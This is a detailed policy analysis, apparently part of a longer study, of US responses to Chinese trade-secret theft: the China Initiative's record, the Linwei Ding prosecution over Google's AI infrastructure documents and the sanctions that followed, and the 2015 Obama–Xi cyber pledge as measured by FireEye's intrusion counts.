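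The department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, which makes the programme hard to assess. The journalists Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao produced the fullest count for MIT Technology Review in December 2021. They started from the department's web page, added cases that officials had removed from the page or linked to the initiative elsewhere, and checked them against court records. The department deleted 39 defendants from the page soon after the reporters sent it questions.

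They found 77 cases. Only 19, or a quarter, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers ordinary trade-secret theft. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which mostly meant academics who had not disclosed Chinese positions or funding. Of the 148 individuals charged, 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted, often of lesser offences than those first charged. Another 95 still faced charges, but proceedings against 71 of them were inactive because they were abroad or missing. The remaining 13 had neither a conviction nor a pending charge.

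Bloomberg News found a similar pattern in a narrower sample, the 50 indictments on the department's web page. Its analysis, which the South China Morning Post carried, found that 20% alleged economic espionage. The largest group, 38%, accused academics of fraud for not disclosing ties to Chinese universities. None of these academics faced a spying charge, and prosecutors had dropped almost half of the cases.

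Several prosecutions failed in quick succession in 2021. In July prosecutors dropped five cases against Chinese researchers within two days, as well as one against a Chinese American researcher in Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). In September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of hiding a Chinese post from NASA. More cases failed after the MIT Technology Review count. Prosecutors abandoned their case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2022, and an appeals court threw out the Kansas chemist Feng Tao's last remaining conviction in 2024.

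The China Initiative was meant to catch spies but ended up prosecuting people for failing to disclose ties to China. An undisclosed post at a Chinese university leaves documents, and the accused is usually in the United States. Theft for a foreign government is much harder to prove, as the AI case against Linwei Ding would also show. Every US attorney's office was looking for cases, and many brought the kind that was easier to prove.

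### The charge of ethnic profiling

About 88% of the people in the MIT Technology Review count were of Chinese heritage. Critics saw a pattern that predated the initiative. ASEE Prism described the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who spent nine months in solitary confinement after his arrest in 1999 and later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data. In 2015 prosecutors dropped a case against the Temple University physicist Xiaoxing Xi because investigators had misunderstood the science. The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, accepted that concern about Chinese espionage was legitimate but argued that the Justice Department's methods did "unacceptable damage to the lives of innocent Chinese Americans".

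The main statistical evidence comes from the legal scholar Andrew Kim, who also carried out the Committee's analysis. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018), he examined a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants, and inferred the defendants' ethnicity from their names. He found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as others. He inferred innocence from how the cases ended, since court records don't establish it.

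Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told MIT Technology Review that nobody knows how many people commit economic espionage, only how many get caught. This seriously weakens any argument from the share of defendants who are Chinese, since China may be responsible for most of the theft. It matters less for Kim's comparison of outcomes. If prosecutors had applied the same standard to everyone, roughly the same proportion of cases should have collapsed whatever the defendant's ethnicity. The gap could still have another cause, such as evidence that prosecutors could not get from China, but it is a better reason to suspect unequal treatment than the 88% figure.

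The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then ran its national security division, said a review had found genuine security concerns behind the cases and no decisions based on bias. He conceded that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to the country. The department would keep prosecuting espionage and trade-secret theft, but as part of an effort against what Olsen, quoted by Inkstick, called "a range of hostile nation-states". Olsen addressed motive but left Kim's figures largely unexplained.

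The senators' questions about Chinese nationals at AI companies suggest that the theft of a frontier model would put the same pressure on investigators. Xu did look for people with ties to China, so the interest in such employees has some basis. But the engineer who drew Xu to Brussels was born in China, and he had to trust the FBI's promise not to prosecute him.

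## The prosecution of Google engineer Linwei Ding

Two years after ending the China Initiative, the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets. Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon, came to California as a student in 2010, worked for two chip-design firms and joined Google in 2019. His case is probably the closest American courts have seen to an insider stealing a frontier model, although he took documents about the infrastructure Google uses to train and run its models, not the weights.

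According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets included information about Tensor Processing Units, the chips that Google designs for AI, and about Google's systems of graphics processing units, the more common kind of AI chip. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A competitor could use this information to design a data centre more quickly, but not to run one of Google's models.

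### How Ding copied the documents

Ding's job gave him access to the documents. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website, Moma, into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The Wire China's account of the trial evidence reports that he uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022 and nearly 600 in total by July. He stopped in the spring of 2023. By then he had transferred 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

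Ding was looking for work in China at the time. A recruiter had introduced him to six companies with little result. In May 2022, the month of the first upload, he spoke to Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. When Yuan later asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Moma, Ding replied that its documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once someone had left the job. American law similarly lets engineers take their general skills to a new employer, but not the old employer's secrets.

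### What Zhisuan offered investors

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ding and Yuan planned to buy many AI chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They pitched the idea to three prominent investment firms in April 2023, but none invested, and Ding left Rongshu that month.

Ding then applied to MiraclePlus, a programme for start-ups founded by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive. It normally pays $300,000 for 7% of each company it accepts. Prosecutors said the product in Ding's demonstration video was really Google's. They also said he listed as a reference a Google vice-president who had never met him, and gave an email address for the vice-president that Ding himself controlled. The day after the supposed vice-president agreed to a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program.

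Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October 2023 to sell a system for linking thousands of AI chips. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In November Ding presented the company at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. He claimed in his slides that fewer than ten people in the world could build such systems and that he was one of them.

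Several of the organisations he approached belonged to the Chinese state. He told Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would co-invest 10 million yuan, and would provide computing power and project support if Lu took part in some form. His list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a government think tank. Around early December he applied to a talent programme overseen by a Shanghai district and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But he made these contacts months after his last upload, and the espionage charges later failed because of that gap.

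### How Google found out

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, while he was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices. The investigator closed the case. Within about two and a half weeks, Ding had downloaded the stolen secrets from the cloud to his own computer. Meanwhile, at Ding's request, an intern was swiping his badge at Google's offices so that he would seem to be there.

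In late December someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access about an hour later, and the next morning he deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents broke down his door on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

A member of Google's security team testified that, by pasting, Ding had removed the authors' names and folder locations that the company's monitoring software relied on. The software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, so a few hundred ordinary-looking PDFs did not stand out. A file of weights is much larger and harder to disguise. But Ding was caught because he advertised what he knew, which an engineer who gave weights privately to one Chinese lab would not need to do.

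### From four counts to fourteen

In March 2024, 22 months after the first upload, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft under section 1832. A new indictment in February 2025 raised the total to 14. It divided the secrets into seven categories and charged each one twice, as theft under section 1832 and as economic espionage under section 1831.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed any secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports. He held that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. Under that section, the benefit to a foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical, whereas section 1832 requires an intended economic benefit to someone.

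Chhabria already had doubts about the evidence. A Zhisuan memo about marketing to public universities and city governments was enough to send the charges to trial, but he called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that he also said at an April 2025 hearing that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

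At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that many of the documents were not really secret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open them and that the company labelled confidential material inconsistently. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

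On 29 January the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours. The verdict suggests that a company's files can qualify as trade secrets even if its security is not good, so lax controls at an AI company might not help an engineer who took its weights very much.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In June Chhabria rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reports. Later that month he upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. That was enough for a conviction under section 1832, but it did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government.

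Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence about state customers came from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download in December 2023, when he was courting those bodies, was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never asked the jury to treat the download as a theft. Ding's lawyer said the prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

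On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that he called it a rare trial in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime. Better presentation by prosecutors alone might not have changed the outcome. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage of the ruling in which Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government or that Ding meant to give anyone in it the secrets. Even in late 2023, he wrote, the evidence suggested only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government".

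That last point is open to challenge, because people who try to profit from a government often intend to benefit it too. A government that buys a better supercomputer benefits even if the seller only wants the money, and in 2025 Chhabria had accepted Zhisuan's plan to sell services to public bodies as a sufficient basis for the charge.

Ding's incompetence may also have helped him. Atkins (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) see this as a sign that a defendant's incompetence can weaken proof that he meant to benefit a foreign state.

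The Justice Department had another setback in July 2026, when it permanently dropped the charges in its first economic espionage case against a Chinese state-owned company, Pangang Group. It had pursued the case for more than a decade and dropped it one week into the trial without explanation, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. State ownership should have made the link to a foreign government easier to show than it was for Zhisuan, so that link is not the only obstacle in these cases.

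### The sentence and both appeals

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint puts his fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500.

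The missing day could matter to Ding, a permanent resident who may face deportation. Immigration law treats a theft offence with a sentence of at least one year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation much harder to fight.

The sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for what he now called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Sentences for theft under the guidelines depend heavily on financial loss, so a range that low suggests that the calculation included little or no loss. The judge in Xu Yanjun's case, by contrast, assumed a loss of about $50 million. Loss estimates can therefore change a sentence by many years, and the estimate for a stolen working model would probably be much higher than it was for the documents Ding took.

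Ding's sentence was not unusual for an engineer in California. Peter Kisang Kim, who consulted stolen Broadcom secrets while working for a Chinese start-up, got eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking Google's self-driving car secrets, according to the department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His case had no link to China, so prosecutors sometimes pursue thefts from Google even without such a link. Chenguang Gong, who took technology for detecting missile launches and pleaded guilty to one theft count, got 46 months, the department announced. A court might see a model that can be used for military hacking as more like Gong's secrets than Kim's.

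By October, Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*) and the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The standard for the government's appeal is probably less demanding than The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says, because the appeals court will consider the question afresh and must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. If the government wins, the court can restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

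### What the ruling means for an insider who takes weights

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies a model's weights and takes them to a private Chinese lab in return for a senior job. Section 1832 fits this case well, because the engineer means to benefit himself and the lab and knows that the theft will harm the developer. The section's ten-year maximum allows a far longer sentence than Ding's.

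Section 1831 would be much harder to use, even if the Chinese army ended up running the model. Prosecutors would need evidence that, at the time of the charged act, the engineer intended or knew that the Chinese government or a body it controlled would benefit. Messages showing that he knew the lab had army contracts might be enough. A general wish to help China catch up in AI probably would not, because Chhabria distinguished between benefiting the Chinese government and benefiting China as a country. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's reading of the statute, but prosecutors will have to plan for his until the appeal is decided.

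Prosecutors can partly avoid the timing problem by charging later acts, because the statute also punishes passing on a stolen secret and knowingly possessing one. If the engineer gave the weights to a lab after learning that it was working for the state, the handover could be a separate offence, and prosecutors would only have to prove what he knew when he handed them over. They could not charge Ding with a handover because they had no evidence of one.

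Without a conviction under section 1831, Ding could still spend years in prison. The government would mainly lose a court's finding that the theft was meant to benefit Beijing, which would have helped it in diplomacy and in asking allies for support.

### The sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026, two months after the acquittal, the State Department used PAIPA to sanction Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. They were the first Chinese targets of the act, though American officials also threatened sanctions over distillation that year. PAIPA requires a significant threat to American security or the economy, but no proof that a foreign government benefited, so the department could treat the theft as a serious national matter even though the sentencing guidelines had recommended at most six months in prison.

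Zhisuan had little to lose, since Ding's lawyers had told the court it was defunct. MiraclePlus was a much more substantial target because it has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, including the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The penalties may include a freeze on MiraclePlus's American assets and restrictions on banking.

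The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, said Washington had given it no warning, and began seeking to have the sanctions lifted. The Wire China reports from the trial that Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 giving MiraclePlus 7% of Zhisuan. All three accounts are hard to reconcile, but the denial and the trial evidence could both be true if MiraclePlus signed the agreement and never paid.

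Even if MiraclePlus did pay, the case against it is weaker than the one against Zhisuan. PAIPA also covers those who give significant financial support for a theft, which is probably the ground for punishing an investor. But MiraclePlus signed seven months after Ding's last upload, so it could not have funded the copying. Prosecutors had also portrayed it as a victim of Ding's deception, at least over his reference. It published a profile boasting that he had built Google's computing platform, which shows that it knew about his experience but not that it knew he had stolen documents. Unless the State Department has other evidence, it seems to be treating investment in a business built on stolen secrets as support for the theft.

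The United States first used the act in February 2026, against the Russian broker Operation Zero. That case was more straightforward because officials could point to both a sale and a likely state user, and they had neither for the Google documents. Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, stole eight hacking tools between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to the broker for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). His employer had meant to sell them only to the American government and selected allies. Operation Zero advertised that its customers included the Russian government. The Treasury sanctioned the broker the same day under a separate cyber order.

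These two uses of PAIPA suggest that the US government could sanction a private Chinese lab that received stolen weights, along with its investors, without waiting for a criminal trial. But in both cases the government acted only after investigators had identified the insider. It may be slower to use PAIPA when a company knows its weights were stolen but not who took them.

### Beijing's draft rules on trade secrets

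China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions "egregious", said Chinese progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures". On 26 October it published draft rules for punishing foreigners who steal Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the ministry could act if an investigation found that an infringement endangered, or posed a real threat to, China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It could ban a foreign company from investing in or trading with China, bar its staff from the country and cancel their work permits. A company could escape the penalties by ending the infringement or paying compensation, and Chinese firms that needed to deal with a penalised company could seek exemptions. The ministry invited comments until 24 November.

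The sanctions may have affected the timing of the ministry's draft more than its content. The draft appeared exactly a week after the sanctions, which is little time to write such rules, and Beijing had been tightening control over its technology all year. In September it gained the power to stop citizens from leaving the country if they had broken technology-export rules in ways that endangered security. On 16 October, three days before the American announcement, it proposed restricting exports of 40 more technologies.

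The notable difference from PAIPA, according to Steptoe, is that the Chinese ministry could act before any harm occurred. The difference may be small in practice, because PAIPA also covers thefts that are only "reasonably likely" to cause a significant threat. Both systems let officials punish a foreign company without a trial. If China adopts the rules, an American decision to sanction a Chinese lab over stolen weights could prompt Beijing to investigate American companies with business in China, even those with no connection to the stolen model.

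## The 2015 Obama–Xi pledge and the intrusion counts around it

Sanctions and prosecutions punish particular people and companies. The Obama administration sought something broader, a promise from China's government to stop hacking companies for commercial gain. Xi Jinping made that promise in Washington on 25 September 2015, and within a year security companies were reporting that Chinese intrusions had fallen by 90%. Of all the episodes since 2014, this one looks most like American pressure reducing Chinese theft, so it matters whether the pressure caused the fall.

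### The threat of sanctions

The threat rested on *Executive Order 13694* (Obama, 2015), the sanctions order of 1 April, which covered hackers and companies that used stolen trade secrets. It covered those companies only if they knew hackers had stolen the secrets and the theft seriously threatened American security or the economy. A large Chinese company with American banks, customers or investors had a great deal to lose from sanctions, unlike a PLA officer who stays in China.

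The administration signaled to Beijing that it might use the order. At the end of August, The Washington Post's *U.S. Developing Sanctions against China over Cyberthefts* reported that officials were preparing "unprecedented economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals who had benefited from stolen secrets. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to target about five companies. According to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015), the package left out the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management. Washington thus kept to its distinction between commercial and traditional espionage just after one of the worst intelligence losses in its history.

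Xi was due in Washington for his first state visit a few weeks later. Glaser and Vitello (2016), in *Xi’s First State Visit to US*, argue that officials timed the leak to force action before he arrived. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing in late August and apparently warned that failing to curb the thefts would spoil the visit. The publicity seems to have helped in this case, although Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, criticised the administration for weighing sanctions in public.

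On 9 September, ten days after the leak, Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's domestic security agencies, arrived as Xi's special envoy. He met Rice, the FBI director and officials from several departments, including the Treasury, which would have imposed the sanctions (The Diplomat, 2015). On the evening of 11 September, the night before he was to go home, the two sides still had no final terms. Junior Chinese officials could not get past the gatehouse for a meeting on the White House grounds, so about two dozen officials and interpreters worked in a hotel until three in the morning, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The Americans wanted Xi to say publicly that China would not help its companies steal intellectual property. The demand nearly prevented a deal, because China had always denied stealing any.

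Beijing eventually agreed, and the Americans said privately that they would not pursue sanctions. Two former American officials who took part in the talks told the newspaper that China gave in because it feared being sanctioned just before the visit. The officials had reason to credit their own diplomacy, but the order of events supports their account. This is good evidence of why China made the promise. The evidence on why the hacking fell is much weaker.

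### What the pledge covers

The two governments published separate lists of what the visit had achieved and did not sign a joint document on hacking. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contain the same agreed sentence, in which each government promises not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

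The promise binds governments, so a Chinese company or criminal gang that hacks on its own account does not break it. The phrase "knowingly support" covers a government that pays or equips private hackers, but probably not one that merely tolerates them, and a government can always claim that it did not know what a contractor was doing. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. To deal with private hackers, each side separately agreed to cooperate with the other's requests for investigation, as far as its own laws allowed.

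The pledge covers only "cyber-enabled" theft, not theft by recruited insiders, so Xu Yanjun did not break it when he began pursuing GE's fan-blade engineer in 2017. The Chinese list also contains a wider statement that countries "should not" misappropriate intellectual property by any means to help their companies. Xu's work did conflict with that, but "should not" is weaker than a promise about what a government will do, and American officials have rarely invoked the statement.

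The condition about intent matters most because it protects traditional espionage, including America's own. A government may still hack a company for information of military or political use. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* describes the pledge as apparently the first time China had accepted a distinction between traditional and commercial espionage. This was a real concession, and Glaser and Vitello report that some Chinese analysts criticised it in private. Xi left out the condition when he summarised the pledge beside Obama, saying that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property. Neither side defined where commercial espionage ends, and The China Story points out that China's broad idea of national security, which includes whole industries, leaves a large grey area.

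The pledge also had no means of verification and no penalty. The two governments set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. The Chinese side of the dialogue included the MSS and the police ministry but not the PLA, even though the only Chinese state hackers prosecutors had charged by then were PLA officers. Obama called the agreement a "common understanding" and asked whether actions would follow the words. He also said he could still impose sanctions for past or future hacking, which seems to conflict with the private assurance his officials had reportedly given.

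In November the leaders of the G20 adopted nearly the same language at their summit in Turkey. They dropped "knowingly", which made the rule stricter, but said only that no country "should" conduct or support such theft. China also reached similar agreements with Britain and several other countries.

### FireEye's count of intrusions

The most detailed evidence on what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, had bought Mandiant, the firm that exposed the PLA's Unit 61398 in 2013. FireEye reviewed 72 hacking groups that it believed worked from China or otherwise served Chinese state interests. It found that these groups carried out 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, between February 2013 and May 2016. Of these, 182 hit American organisations and 80 hit victims in 25 other countries.

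FireEye published its monthly figures as a chart, and journalists read values from it. The table's figures for February 2013 and April 2016 come from a newspaper report that China Watch Canada (2016) reposted, and the other three come from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

| Month | Active compromises | Context |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 | Mandiant publishes its report on Unit 61398 |
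| April 2014 | More than 70 | Last full month before the indictment of the PLA officers |
| July 2015 | 40 | Sanctions order in force; no public reports yet of a plan to use it against China |
| April 2016 | A handful | Seven months after the pledge |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | Last month in the chart |

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit and thought Chinese officials might have arranged it to avoid embarrassing him. It concluded that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes" rather than a turning point.

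Based on the figures in the table, American pressure may have contributed more to the decline than that conclusion suggests. By July 2015 the count had fallen by at least 40%, and neither the pledge nor the reports of planned sanctions can explain that decline. But roughly half of the total fall came after July 2015, when the count dropped from 40 to fewer than five in ten months, a much steeper fall in percentage terms.

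The chart probably makes the decline look steeper than it was. Dark Reading describes the figures as numbers of successful attacks, but the chart shows "active" compromises. If it showed only new break-ins, four or five months at the early rate would have reached the total of 262. FireEye must have counted an intrusion in every month that the hackers stayed inside. The count can therefore fall because victims remove old intruders, even if new ones keep arriving at the same rate. Mandiant also reported that in half the cases it investigated in 2015, the intruders had been inside for at least 146 days before anyone noticed. In June 2016 FireEye could not yet have discovered many of the intrusions that were active in April and May, so the figures for those months are almost certainly too low and less reliable than the figure for July 2015.

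A security company also sees only part of the hacking. FireEye drew on its investigations for clients and on data from its own products. It believed these gave a reasonable picture of Chinese activity, but acknowledged that its view varied by region depending on its customers. It did not publish how many customers it had each year, so readers cannot calculate the number of intrusions per customer. A group that switches to unfamiliar tools may also drop out of the count while it is still hacking.

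Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye describes ten examples, including three groups that entered four firms connected with making semiconductors, and one that was collecting files on navigation software at an American technology company. In several cases the hackers were packaging data to take away, but login details were the only data FireEye reported seeing leave in the ten examples. Files on navigation or military projects could have served the PLA as well as a Chinese company, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not tell the two purposes apart without knowing how the hackers' sponsors used the data.

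Other observers saw a fall too. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) found security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told the Los Angeles Times in April 2017 that Chinese hacks against American companies had dropped by more than 90% in a year and a half. This matches FireEye's 90% partly by coincidence, since FireEye measured the two years to mid-2016 and Alperovitch started counting at about the time of the pledge. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in February 2018 that Chinese cyber activity was still well below its level before the pledge. His testimony is more persuasive because his agencies had sources that no security company has, and he worked for an administration that was building a case against China.

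### Why the intrusions fell

The timing of the 2014 indictment best matches the start of the decline. Prosecutors announced it in May, and FireEye's count began to fall around the middle of that year. American officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had scaled back its commercial hacking after the charges. But the indictment named five officers in one unit, and it is not obvious why charging them would have affected dozens of groups, some of which probably had little to do with the military.

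Xi's anti-corruption campaign fits the timing of the fall almost as well. Its launch, by January 2013, was too early to explain a fall that began in mid-2014, but the campaign reached the top of the armed forces only later. On 30 June 2014, six weeks after the indictment, the Communist Party expelled Xu Caihou, a former vice-chairman of the commission that runs the PLA. Officers who had been using military hackers to enrich themselves and their friends then had a new reason to stop, apart from the indictment. The two events were so close together that monthly counts cannot separate their effects.

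The reorganisation of the PLA came too late to start the decline, since Xi created the new force for cyber and space operations on 31 December 2015. Officers who knew change was coming may have cut back on unauthorised work beforehand, and the upheaval could explain some of the low figures for 2016. The threat of sanctions also came too late to explain the first year of the decline, but it could have contributed to the steeper fall that began after July 2015, before the reorganisation.

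Alternatively, theft may have fallen much less than detected intrusions did. PLA units were often careless, as the lunch breaks visible in the 2014 indictment show, while hackers working for the MSS tended to be harder to catch. If Beijing moved commercial hacking from the PLA to the MSS, security companies would detect far fewer intrusions even if China kept stealing what it valued most. In 2016 FireEye described the threat as "less voluminous but more focused," which is consistent with this. A Reuters report carried by NDTV also describes Chinese hackers turning to targets in Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, while one group seemed to have ended a spree against American energy companies.

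Intrusions should have fallen more in the United States than elsewhere if American pressure was the main cause, and by similar amounts everywhere if the cause lay inside China. The 80 foreign compromises could have served as a rough control group, but FireEye did not publish separate monthly figures for them. It did report a decline across the United States and the 25 other countries combined, which slightly favours causes inside China. Even a full comparison would have been imperfect, because China was making similar promises to other governments, and the groups that moved on from American targets would have raised the foreign figures.

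The counts show that detected Chinese intrusions fell sharply between 2014 and 2016 and that the pledge did not start the decline. Without a control group, they cannot show how much of the decline Washington caused. The most plausible reading is that American pressure and Xi's own wish to control his hackers both contributed. The Los Angeles Times cites experts who thought Xi agreed partly because the deal helped him discipline the military. If so, similar pressure would achieve less when Chinese leaders want the thefts to continue, as they might with a frontier model.

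### How the pledge eroded

CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to China's government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after Xi's pledge, starting the next day. In November William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said he had seen "no indication" of a change in China's behaviour, though anonymous officials told The Washington Post that China's military had cut back its hacking. Some operations may have taken time to wind down.

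The Trump administration at first kept the pledge in place, and at a meeting in Washington in October 2017 both governments said they would continue to carry it out. Less than eight weeks later, on 27 November, prosecutors in Pittsburgh announced charges against Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei, who worked for or owned part of Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou.

Prosecutors accused them of stealing about 407 gigabytes of data from the German engineering company Siemens in 2015 and of reading the emails of an economist at Moody's Analytics. The theft from Trimble, an American maker of positioning technology, matters most here because it involved commercial information and began within three months of the pledge. Trimble had spent years developing a way to make location data on phones and tablets more accurate. According to the indictment, Wu and others took at least 275 megabytes from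 its network between December 2015 and March 2016, including design documents and business plans that would have helped a competitor.

Even so, the case did not prove that China had broken the pledge, because the pledge covered only thefts with a government role and prosecutors alleged none. China had also promised to cooperate with investigations, but the Justice Department later said that it had asked Beijing for help with the case before announcing the charges and had received no meaningful response.

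American officials became much blunter in 2018. In March the US Trade Representative concluded that China's government had conducted and supported intrusions into American commercial networks for over a decade. Much of the detailed evidence, including material from the 2014 indictment, predated the pledge, so it was stronger evidence of a long-standing practice than of a recent breach. In a November update, the Trade Representative found that the intrusions were continuing. That same month Attorney General Jeff Sessions said China had not kept its commitment. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, also said in November that China was well outside the agreement, although he acknowledged that hacking had dropped sharply after 2015. In December officials called the APT10 intrusions a violation of the pledge.

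These statements came during a trade war, when the administration had an interest in showing that China broke its promises. But CrowdStrike, a private firm whose co-founder had reported the 90% drop a year earlier, also said China was the most active state behind the intrusions it detected in the first half of 2018. The targets included drug, mining and transport companies. In 2017 Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations had warned that Beijing might return to hacking if relations soured over trade or Taiwan. The later rise fits his warning, but Boyusec's alleged thefts from Trimble do not, because they happened while relations were still fairly good.

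China has never admitted to the theft that the pledge was meant to stop. Days before making the pledge, Xi told The Wall Street Journal that his government did not engage in the theft of commercial secrets "in any form". Beijing later told American officials that it had investigated the theft from the Office of Personnel Management and found it to be an ordinary crime. In September 2018 it dismissed accusations of intellectual-property theft in an official paper on the trade dispute. This position made the pledge easier for Xi to give, since he was formally promising only to carry on as before. It also left American officials with no admitted baseline for judging whether China had kept the pledge.

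### Whether the pledge covers weights stolen for military use

The pledge would cover Chinese state hackers who stole a model's weights to help a Chinese AI company, but not those who stole them so that the PLA could use them to search American software for weaknesses. Under the definition Washington insisted on in 2015, the second kind of theft would be traditional espionage.

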